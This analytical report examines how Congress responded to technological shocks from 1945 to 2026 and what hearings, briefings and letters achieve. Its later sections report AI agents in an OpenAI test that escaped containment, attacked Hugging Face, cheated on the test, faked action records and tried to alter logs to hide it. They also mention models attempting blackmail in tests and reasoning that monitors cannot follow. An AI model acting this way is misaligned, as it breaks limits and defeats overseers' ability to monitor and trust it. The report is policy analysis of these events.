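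In April 1958 Eisenhower sent Congress a bill for a civilian space agency that would absorb an aeronautics research body founded in 1915. The armed services wanted to keep their own space programmes. Johnson wanted a strong policy board above the new agency, and Eisenhower eventually accepted a council chaired by the president. He signed the act creating NASA on 29 July, 298 days after the launch of Sputnik. Congress left most technical decisions to the agency, but it kept control of the budget, and each chamber set up a permanent committee on space.

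The education law of the same year had less to do with satellites. Supporters of federal aid to education had been defeated for years by fears of federal control of schools and by disputes over racial segregation and public money for Catholic schools. Rep. Carl Elliott, an Alabama Democrat, was already holding hearings on student aid before the launch. Afterwards, he and Sen. Lister Hill, also of Alabama, presented the idea as a defence measure called the National Defense Education Act. Conservatives such as Sen. Barry Goldwater still opposed it, and the House replaced its scholarships with loans, but Eisenhower signed it on 2 September, 333 days after Sputnik. The act provided roughly $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows very well, because it was people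 who already wanted student loans who connected them to the Soviet satellite.

Both laws were attempts to catch up. Hardly anyone in Congress wanted to slow American rocketry, so the speed of the response is weak evidence of how Congress would treat a bill to restrain a technology.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 researchers in California showed that they could insert genes from another organism into bacteria, which then copied them, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking their colleagues to suspend certain experiments until someone had assessed the dangers. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines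 ranked experiments by their presumed risk, required stricter containment for the riskier ones and prohibited the most dangerous.

The guidelines applied only to federally funded researchers, so a company that paid for its own research could ignore them. This was the main argument for a law. Another was that local governments had begun to act. Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976, and scientists worried about having to follow different rules in every city.

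Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978. Sen. Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an independent commission to regulate the research. Rep. Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat, preferred to have the federal health department do it. They also disagreed about whether federal law should preempt state and local rules, the issue that held up the oil spill law for years. At first many scientists would have accepted a federal law in exchange for uniform rules. As the bills became stricter, universities and the American Society for Microbiology lobbied hard against them.

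The evidence also changed in 1977, when specialists concluded that the weakened strain of bacteria most laboratories used was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. New experiments suggested that similar exchanges of genes happen in nature. That September, Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill. Narrower bills failed in 1978, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in January 1979.

Scientists had put the subject on the agenda, and they more or less took it off again when many of them changed their minds. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and the research caused no known epidemic. People often call this a triumph of self-regulation, which is fair, but it was also lucky. If the original fears had been correct, relying on voluntary compliance might have been a serious mistake.

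### Dolly

In February 1997 a team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that it had produced Dolly, a clone of an adult sheep. Many biologists had thought it impossible to clone an adult mammal. Legislators saw at once that someone might try to clone a human, and almost all opposed it. Sen. Kit Bond, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill within a week. On 4 March President Clinton barred the use of federal money for cloning humans. In June, after a report from his bioethics commission, Clinton asked Congress for a temporary ban that would also cover private research.

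Nearly everyone wanted to ban the cloning of babies, but a ban was difficult because the same technique could produce cloned embryos for medical research, with no birth intended. Opponents of abortion wanted to ban that use too, while scientists, patients' groups and the biotechnology industry wanted to protect it.

In early 1998 a physicist, Richard Seed, said he planned to clone people, and Senate Republicans tried to pass a broad ban quickly. They got 42 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate. The House passed broad bans in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate passed neither. In 2007 the House voted down a narrower ban that would not have restricted embryo research, and Congress never enacted a ban on human cloning.

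Each side evidently preferred no new law to the other side's bill. Both probably found the lack of a law easier to accept because Clinton had issued an order on federal funding, the Food and Drug Administration claimed it could already regulate human cloning, and no cloned babies had been born.

### September 2001, the bank rescue and SolarWinds

Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, 44 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and President George W. Bush signed it the next day. The Justice Department had sought several of these powers since the 1990s, and Congress had rejected some of them. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a compromise with more safeguards, but House leaders replaced it with a text closer to what the administration wanted. The House passed the bill 357 to 66 and the Senate 98 to 1. But members insisted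 that 16 of the surveillance provisions expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them.

Congress passed the bank rescue even faster. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal that would have let the department spend $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets without court review. Congressional negotiators added a special inspector general, an oversight panel and a requirement that the Treasury get the money in instalments. The House still rejected the bill on 29 September, by 228 votes to 205. Many Republicans objected to such a large government role in the market, and members of both parties had heard from furious constituents. US share prices fell by about 7% that day. The Senate then passed a version with higher deposit insurance and a large package of tax breaks, and the House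 accepted it on 3 October with 58 more votes in favour than before. Bush signed it within hours, 18 days after the bankruptcy.

*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, says that the Treasury had drafted the three-page proposal months before the crisis. This seems to merge two documents. Treasury officials wrote a confidential memo in April 2008 on how to rescue the banks if necessary, but the three-page bill came in September. The Treasury had therefore worked out options in advance but not much statutory text. The options probably mattered more. Within two weeks of the law's passage, the Treasury decided to buy shares in banks, which the April memo had considered, rather than the mortgage assets that members had spent most of their time discussing.

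Congress responded much more slowly to the SolarWinds breach. In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. By 13 December the public knew that suspected Russian spies had used software from the company SolarWinds to get into federal agencies as well, nine by the final count. The Hill's *Lawmakers mull way forward on cyber after it's cut from defense bill* points out that no law had required FireEye to tell the government. Members of both parties concluded that companies should have to report major breaches. In May 2021 criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline company, and petrol ran short in parts of the South and the East Coast.

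Even so, the proposal failed in December 2021. Its sponsors had hoped to attach it to the annual defence authorisation, a bill that Congress can hardly let fail. Sen. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, thought the rules on reporting ransom payments would burden too many businesses. CyberScoop's *Cyber incident reporting mandates suffer another congressional setback* reports conflicting accounts from congressional aides of what happened next. One said the two sides had settled their differences just too late, and another blamed Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, for blocking the measure.

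Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and five days later the Senate unanimously approved the requirement to report cyber incidents. The Justice Department was still unhappy that reports would not also go to the FBI, according to Hunton's *Cyber Incident Reporting Language in Omnibus Bill Headed to President Biden's Desk* (2022). Congress included the requirement in a large spending bill, which President Biden signed on 15 March. Holland & Knight's *Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements for Critical Infrastructure Sectors Signed into Law* (2022) attributes the final push to pass the requirement to fear that Russia would retaliate with cyberattacks for the American response to the invasion.

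The law gives companies in critical sectors 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. But Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which companies and incidents to cover, and the duty doesn't begin until CISA has done so. Congress allowed two years for a proposed rule and another 18 months for the final one. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and then missed the October 2025 deadline. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope and less overlap with other reporting rules. In spring 2026, a funding lapse at CISA's parent department delayed further meetings with industry. That July, CISA still expected to finish in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

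It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* advised companies that this was one of their final chances to press for changes. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, the rule was still pending on 10 November, and only civilian federal agencies had to report incidents to CISA. By then, about 1,700 days had passed since Biden signed the law, nearly four times as long as Congress had taken to pass it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, cites the lack of a settled definition of a reportable incident as a warning for AI proposals that rely on equally vague terms.

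### The seven cases compared

| Shock | Days to law | Did text or a proposal already exist? | Main opposition | Who gained or kept power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 6 August 1945 | 360 | Yes, a War Department draft, but Congress enacted a rival bill | Scientists opposed the War Department's bill. Groves and supporters of military control opposed McMahon's | The president and a civilian commission, under a strong joint committee |
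| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | 298 (space), 333 (education) | Partly. The education proposals were older than the launch | Military services with space programmes, and opponents of federal involvement in schools | Executive agencies, while Congress controlled their budgets |
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | No law | No | Scientists and universities | The NIH, through guidelines |
| Dolly, February 1997 | No law | Apparently not, but members wrote bills within days | Supporters of embryo research, and opponents of any ban that allowed it | The president, through limits on federal funding |
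| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 45 | Yes, surveillance proposals from the 1990s | Civil liberties groups and a minority in Congress | The executive, with some powers due to expire |
| Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 18 | Partly, a Treasury memo with options | Many House Republicans and some Democrats | The Treasury, under new oversight bodies |
| SolarWinds, 13 December 2020 | 457 | Yes, a commission's recommendations | Some Senate Republicans, and the Justice Department on the details | CISA, which decides whom the law covers |

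In all seven cases, including the two in which Congress passed nothing, the executive branch ended up making most of the decisions. The amount of control Congress kept varied more. It kept the most in 1946, after nearly a year of argument, but in 2008 it took less than three weeks to secure oversight bodies and a requirement that funds be released in instalments.

gabsherm argues that proposals, relationships and trusted people that exist before a crisis determine the content of crisis laws "almost entirely". The cyber reporting law supports this. A federal commission had published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity nine months before the SolarWinds breach became public, and the law drew heavily on them. The atomic case is a serious exception. The War Department had the draft, the president's endorsement and friendly committees, and it still lost to a senator who introduced the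 winning bill more than four months after Hiroshima. A ready text seems to help most when Congress is in too much of a hurry to write another.

### Does Congress act fast only after visible harm?

Congress passed its two fastest laws in this group, the bank rescue and the PATRIOT Act, while the damage was visible to everyone. It passed nothing on gene splicing or cloning, which had injured nobody. SolarWinds did real damage, but the theft of files was hard to show on television, and the law took 457 days. The contrast between the Exxon Valdez spill and Three Mile Island suggests the same pattern. The bank rescue offers something like a before-and-after test, because the House voted no, saw share prices collapse and voted yes four days later. However, the Senate had added tax breaks and higher deposit insurance in between, and some members may have switched for those.

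Sputnik is a counterexample. It hurt no one, but it led to two major laws within eleven months. Fear of a rival had much the same effect as harm. The cyber law, too, finally passed because members expected attacks from Russia, not because of attacks that had already happened. It's unclear how to count the atomic bombs. They killed well over 100,000 people, but nearly all of the dead were in Japan, and most American legislators saw the bombs as the weapons that had ended the war.

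The generalisation holds in all seven cases if "fast" means within two months, but Sputnik is a counterexample if it means within a year.

Harm probably does not fully explain even the fastest laws. In 2001 and 2008 the president demanded action, the leaders of both parties agreed, and delay itself seemed dangerous. The cases without harm also differ in what the bills would have done. The Sputnik laws spent money and created new programmes, and few people lost anything by them. The bills on gene splicing and cloning would have restricted scientists and companies, who were well organised and could explain to legislators what they would lose. If these differences matter, a Chinese breakthrough in AI could produce new research funding fairly quickly even if no one had been hurt, while a bill to restrain American developers would face the kind of opposition that stopped Kennedy's bill in 1977.

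### Are fast laws bad laws?

Critics of crisis legislation usually start with the PATRIOT Act. Its Section 215 let investigators obtain business records relevant to a terrorism case. The government secretly used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which the public learned only in 2013. The following year a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case where the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it that June, more than 13 years after passing the act.

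Legal scholars have debated how legislatures respond to crises mostly in the context of finance. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), Roberta Romano argues that legislators in a crisis know too little about its causes, adopt whatever proposals are already available, and pass laws that are very hard to repeal. She recommends that such laws expire automatically unless Congress reviews and renews them. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), John Coffee responds that industry defeats most reforms in normal times because companies follow the details and the public doesn't, so a strong law can pass only in a crisis. If Coffee is right, a Congress that decides against a hasty law will usually end up passing none.

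The best historical evidence for waiting comes from 1945 and 1946, which offer a rare comparison between a fast bill and a slow one on the same subject. If the May-Johnson bill had passed as quickly as its sponsors wanted, the army would have kept much more control over atomic research, and the president would have had less control over the commission. Congress instead took ten more months and created a civilian agency and a committee to oversee it. The history of recombinant DNA also supports waiting. A strict law in 1977 would probably have written into statute some precautions that the NIH was able to relax less than two years later.

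But the Atomic Energy Act had serious faults. The President and the Bomb notes that last-minute changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets, including the death penalty for people who meant to harm the United States. The death penalty was harsher than the prison terms in the May-Johnson bill, which had outraged the scientists. The act also cut off atomic cooperation with Britain, partly because very few members knew that Roosevelt had promised to continue it. The executive had kept the promise secret, so most members did not learn of it during a year of deliberation.

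Not all of the fast laws look bad in hindsight. The government recovered most of the money it spent under the bank rescue, which had a final cost of roughly $30 billion. Economists still dispute how much of the economic recovery was due to the rescue and how much to the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The cyber reporting law took 25 times as long to pass as the bank rescue, and more than four years after it passed, companies still did not have to report under it.

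Comparing outcomes can also make fast laws look worse than they are, because Congress hurries when the situation is already terrible, and the years that follow will often be bad whatever the law contains. Judging the law's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it.

Speed seems to matter less than whether Congress can find out what an agency is doing and correct it. The expiry dates in the PATRIOT Act were a sensible precaution, and an approaching deadline helped force the 2015 reform. But Congress had renewed Section 215 in 2006 and 2011, when most of the public and many members did not know that the government was using it to collect phone records in bulk. An expiry date would be useful in an AI law, and much more useful if the law also required the agency to report how it used its powers.

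### What famous cases hide

These seven cases are well known largely because they were dramatic or because Congress did something important afterwards, so they exaggerate how often shocks lead to laws. In May 1997, three months after the announcement of Dolly, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Congress passed no law in response, so few histories of legislation would mention it. Including gene splicing and cloning corrects this bias only a little, since those failures to legislate are also famous and left hearings and bills to study. A fairer test would be to list all the sudden technical advances of a period before looking up what Congress did about each.

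The sample also leaves out laws that Congress passed without a shock. In 2008, Congress banned employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic tests, 13 years after members first introduced a bill, and no single event explains the timing. Leaving out such laws probably makes shocks seem to contribute more than they do.

The figures in the table depend on which event each count starts from. The cyber reporting law came 457 days after SolarWinds, 312 days after the attack on Colonial Pipeline and 19 days after the invasion of Ukraine, so the choice of event can make Congress look slow or quick to react to danger. All three events contributed to the law, as the threshold model would predict. After a year with five shocks, any single count of days for a law about AI would be equally open to argument.

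## What hearings, briefings and letters achieve

By early December 2026, none of the year's shocks had led to a federal law regulating frontier AI. Members of Congress had responded mostly through oversight. They wrote letters, attended closed briefings and questioned witnesses in public to find out what agencies and companies were doing. None of this changes a company's legal duties, so its value depends on what members learn and whether they later use it.

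### What each tool can compel

| Tool | Who can use it | What it can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Nothing | The recipient can ignore it or answer selectively |
| Closed briefing | Usually a committee, by agreement with the people giving the briefing | Nothing | The public learns little, and there is often no transcript |
| Open hearing | A committee or subcommittee, if its chair agrees | Nothing, though lying to the committee is a crime | Invited witnesses can decline |
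| Subpoena | A committee or its chair, depending on the committee's rules | Testimony and documents | Witnesses can refuse to incriminate themselves or fight the subpoena in court |
| Contempt | A majority of the whole chamber | Up to a year in prison and a $100,000 fine | The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute |

A letter from a committee chair is more of a threat than a letter from the minority, because the chair may be able to follow it with a subpoena. Minority members mostly have to rely on publicity.

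Closed briefings allow officials to discuss classified material, and they can change votes. On 7 March 2024, intelligence officials privately briefed the House Energy and Commerce Committee about the video app TikTok. The committee voted 50 to 0 the same day for a bill to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, and a version of the bill became law 48 days later. But voters could not judge the evidence that had persuaded the committee.

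Committees also use transcribed interviews, which are closed sessions with a full written record. They can last all day, whereas each member usually gets five minutes to question witnesses at a public House hearing.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1927 that Congress can compel testimony it needs to legislate. An AI company would have trouble arguing that Congress has no such need, and trade secrecy does not by itself excuse a refusal. Enforcing a subpoena is harder. Starting in 2021, the Justice Department prosecuted two former Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, for contempt, but it declined to prosecute two others whom the House had referred. Congress can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. The House subpoenaed former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. In principle, either chamber can arrest a witness itself, but neither has done so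 since the 1930s.

### Patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways Congress supervises federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress regularly examines a sample of an agency's work through audits, reports and hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to inspect an agency's decisions and complain about them, and acts when they complain. Many scholars in the early 1980s thought Congress neglected its duty to supervise agencies, but McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members had chosen the fire alarm method because it took less effort.

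Members have good reasons to prefer alarms. When they patrol, they spend much of their time on decisions that bother nobody, and they can miss serious violations outside their sample. With alarms, the people affected do most of the searching, and the member who helps them gets the credit. Congress still does some patrolling. Joel Aberbach found in *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1990) that oversight grew from about 8% of committees' hearing and meeting days in 1961 to 25% in 1983.

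McCubbins and Schwartz's argument about agencies applies less well to AI companies. Oversight by alarm works only if someone outside the company notices the problem. Hugging Face did notice OpenAI's models in its systems, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. The company that built the model usually has the best evidence and the most to lose by publishing it. If Congress relies on alarms to oversee AI, it relies largely on companies to report themselves.

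Other research has examined whether investigations have consequences for their targets. In *Investigating the President* (2016), Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler analysed nearly 13,000 days of congressional hearings into the executive branch between 1898 and 2014. Using polls from the 1950s onwards, they found that 20 extra days of hearings in a month lowered the president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points. Because committees may prefer to investigate presidents who are already unpopular, Kriner and Schickler also ran a survey experiment. The same allegations of misconduct did more damage when respondents read that they came from a congressional committee than when they were not attributed to one.

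If the effect is proportional, a single day of hearings lowers a president's approval rating by about an eighth of a point, which no poll could detect. Sustained hearings evidently matter more than any one dramatic session. Kriner and Schickler also found that the House investigates much more when the president's opponents control it, while the pattern in the Senate is weaker. Their measurements don't show how hearings affect companies, which don't need the approval of a national majority.

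### Who shaped the hearings of 2023 and 2024

After ChatGPT's release, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) examines what the participants took for granted. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages from the hearings into themes. The analysis draws on political theorist Steven Lukes's argument that people can exercise power by shaping what others believe is in their own interest, and on Langdon Winner's claim that early choices about a technology are hard to reverse.

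Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators shared:

- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies building AI are advancing American values against China's.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that his company hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not do so. Two months later the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Leach argues that such beliefs about AI made present harms seem worth accepting and limits on development seem futile or un-American. Blumenthal, for example, knew that some experts had called for a pause in AI development but said he didn't think it would happen.

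Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen. The paper's appendix, which lists all 21 witnesses, shows a more mixed group. Eight belonged only to the technology industry, three combined it with academia or research on AI ethics, and two had left it. The industry's share is therefore 38% counting only the first group, 52% including the second, and 62% including all three. The highest figure includes William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who came to warn senators about the company. Even so, no witness represented a trade union. The first three hearings, which dealt with the general rules for AI, included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the president of Microsoft.

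The study's main weakness is that only one person coded the testimony, so Leach couldn't measure how often two readers agreed about what a passage meant. The paper also doesn't report how often each belief came up, so readers have to trust that the quoted examples are typical. Finally, Leach set out to find dominant shared beliefs, which made finding some likely.

It's also unclear who influenced whom. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Sen. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, using the same cliché. Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony, because he spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally spoke at the third, in September.

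Some of what happened at the hearings doesn't fit Leach's account well. Altman himself proposed a federal agency to license powerful models, and that September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, then the subcommittee's senior Republican, included licensing in a framework for legislation. Leach also treats the promise of new discoveries as hype that AI will never live up to. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 have made Altman's prediction about discoveries look considerably more credible, though AI has not cured cancer.

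### The closed forums of 2023

Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. He held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023 with Martin Heinrich, another Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 150 people took part, and the subjects included elections, jobs and national security. The first forum included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, along with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer kept reporters out of the discussions and said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI.

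Senators mostly listened at the first forum and could not question the guests as they would at a hearing. Hawley stayed away, objecting that the Senate was taking private advice from monopolists. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also criticised the decision to hold the forum in private.

In May 2024 the four organisers published a roadmap that recommended $32 billion for AI. They asked existing committees to consider legislation on most questions, and the roadmap contained no bill. It came out more than 17 months after ChatGPT's release and less than six months before an election, and no comprehensive law followed.

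The forums may well have taught senators a good deal. Participants published written statements, but nobody had to defend a position on the record. A show of hands in favour of some role for government hid disagreements that a bill would have had to settle, such as who should license models or whether federal law should preempt state law.

### What Congress learned after the shocks of 2026

In May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic executives gave the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Mythos Preview, in which the model identified software vulnerabilities and reasoned about them. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) relied on two unnamed people, one of them a committee aide. They said members asked about chip exports to China, the dangers to water systems, and a legal dispute between Anthropic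 and the Defense Department. Members also asked whether the dispute was affecting other agencies' use of AI, including at the cybersecurity agency CISA, which reportedly lacked full access to Mythos.

The demonstration let members see for themselves what Anthropic had announced in April. But Anthropic ran it, and watching a company's demonstration is a much weaker check than having an independent expert test the model. The public learned almost nothing new about Mythos. The aide concluded that federal agencies urgently needed access to such models, a conclusion that was also in Anthropic's interest.

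The hearing on 4 June put more on the public record. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told the subcommittee that criminals had used an AI model to help find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Google had worked with the software's maker to fix the flaw before the criminals could use it widely. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, called this the only confirmed case of its kind that Google had observed. She also said that attackers did not need the newest models, because weaker ones could do similar work inside well-designed software. Restricting access to Mythos would therefore not stop such attacks.

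But Google had already published the case, and much of the statement promoted Google's defensive products. Another witness at the hearing, Chris Meserole, directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. He testified that the new models' cyber abilities followed a long-standing trend. If he was right, Mythos shocked Congress mainly because members hadn't been following the trend. Meserole declined to recommend any policy.

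Letters led to a more revealing exchange, although it's hard to say how much the letters themselves achieved. On 10 August, Reps. Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led 29 House Democrats in asking OpenAI how it had monitored its agents. Reuters had reported, according to Stanciuc, that monitoring systems were switched off during earlier tests. OpenAI replied three weeks later, mainly by pointing Casar to material already public, including a conference presentation, a company blog post, and assessments by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

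In a letter dated 2 September, which his office published, Casar called the reply insufficient. He also used the new reports to show that the incident was much larger than OpenAI had first suggested. About 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs, and none had alerted a human. They had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, eight weeks before the company's disclosure. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the tests continued both times.

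OpenAI gave its conference presentation before the House Democrats wrote, and it may have planned the later reports anyway. The letters' clearer achievement was a public list of what the company hadn't answered. Casar named nine points, including these:

- how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission
- how the company had classified the models under its own safety rules, and when
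- whether it had told law enforcement about the incident
- what happened to the passwords and data the models took.

Casar also complained that the outside investigators had only six days of supervised access and that their inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July. They could not trace the use of message boards back to May or follow the compromise of OpenAI's own systems beyond mid-July. Casar set a deadline of 15 September but had no power to enforce it.

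Hawley, who was also investigating OpenAI, was in a stronger position because he chaired a subcommittee. He invited Altman to the hearing on 30 September, but Altman declined. OpenAI told Roll Call (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026) that the invitation had arrived five days before the hearing, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in the preceding weeks. The short notice is a reasonable excuse, but a chief executive in a private meeting doesn't have to answer a hostile senator under oath and on camera.

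In Altman's absence, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the most detailed account of OpenAI's incident. According to Liu, he testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that the 1,200 on the message board had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it. He said the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal. Casar had cited some of these figures four weeks earlier, so part of what the hearing added was sworn testimony and a chance for senators to ask what the figures meant.

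Some of the testimony was directly useful for writing a law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained that hacking statutes often require proof of intent, which is hard to obtain when an AI agent acts without instructions. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for certain damage even if it was not careless. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned that some models already reasoned in language that humans could not fully understand. When a senator asked how anyone could monitor them, Hobbhahn replied that researchers had no reliable solution.

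The hearing gave the senators the same facts about OpenAI's agents, but they drew different conclusions. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents cause, and was preparing a bill. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, warned that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Ernst and Gallego's disagreement about China did not depend on the facts about OpenAI's agents.

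A lawsuit may eventually reveal more. The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the Hugging Face incident broke the state's computer-access law. OpenAI says the case has no merit. If a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs could demand OpenAI's internal documents.

### The Nvidia hearings

Congress was much more forceful with Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier AI. In November 2026, news organisations reported on a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, and lawmakers worried that restricted chips had reached China through Megaspeed.

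On 12 November three Republican committee chairs asked Huang, a Commerce Department official and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, to appear. This was the second request (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang*, 2026). Five days later, the Select Committee announced that Huang and Teter would come voluntarily (*Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress*, 2026). House members questioned Huang under oath for more than 11 hours on 1 December and Teter the next day, and Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

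At that hearing the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to be used if he fails to appear on 17 December. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reports no audible opposition. Lutnick had agreed to testify in public only after repeated negotiations and threats of a subpoena. The committee's Republican chair and senior Democrat also said they were open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board.

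The questioning drew out information that companies and officials had not volunteered. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that a top House Republican had already said that Huang, in the closed session, "recanted" his earlier position on smuggling. Huang also disclosed that President Trump had called him twice during his brief absence as chief executive. Sen. Andy Kim said Teter had testified to having direct access to shape export rules before the Commerce Department issued them, and to sharing drafts with Chinese companies.

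Congress questioned Huang and Teter separately, so it could compare their answers. PBS News' *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Jensen Huang testimony in widening inquiry* (2026) reports that Teter contradicted Huang's testimony. Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reports that a Republican senator also demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company. By contrast, senators investigating OpenAI in September had neither its chief executive to question nor its full logs.

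None of this proves that anyone broke the law. Nvidia maintains that it complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) accuses Huang of "willful blindness" and presents excerpts that the chairmen chose. The chairmen also released the full transcript, so readers can check the accusation for themselves, as they could not with the Mythos demonstration.

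The affair had a suspected wrongdoer and a rule that somebody may have broken, although it was not a capability shock. Documents could establish whether restricted chips had reached China and who knew. After OpenAI's disclosure, by contrast, members first had to work out what had happened and then whether any law covered it. The politics also differed, because both parties already favoured keeping advanced chips from China, and the House chairs had bills on the subject that they wanted to pass by the end of the year. The personal scandal surely helped too. We can't say which of these differences mattered most, but danger from AI was evidently not enough by itself to get a chief executive to testify.

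### Theatre or record

*Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary by thezvi on a mid-2025 House hearing about AI and China, lends support to the view that hearings are theatre. Much of the session consisted of prepared statements about beating China. One member played a film clip to illustrate a rogue AI army. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised superintelligence at the end of her time, leaving none for an answer. Members have an incentive to perform because a sharp exchange can spread online. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Ju Yeon Park measured grandstanding in House hearings between 1997 and 2016 and found more of it among members with less power over policy.

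At the same hearing, however, Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, gave members a valuable warning that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. Members asked about models that had attempted blackmail in tests and about AI that could do its own research. Thezvi complains that Clark held back and reassured the committee too much. Even so, Congress had a specific forecast on the record more than a year before AI began settling famous mathematical problems, and it passed no law to prepare.

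The best case for hearings comes from the 1930s, when the Senate investigated the causes of the 1929 stock market crash. Its counsel, Ferdinand Pecora, used subpoenaed bank records to question the country's leading financiers, who had to explain favours to friends and years in which they had paid no income tax. Congress passed securities laws in 1933 and 1934 and created the Securities and Exchange Commission. Public anger and a new president with large majorities in Congress also contributed.

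Other records take much longer to matter. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Internal documents later undermined their testimony, which became notorious. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009.

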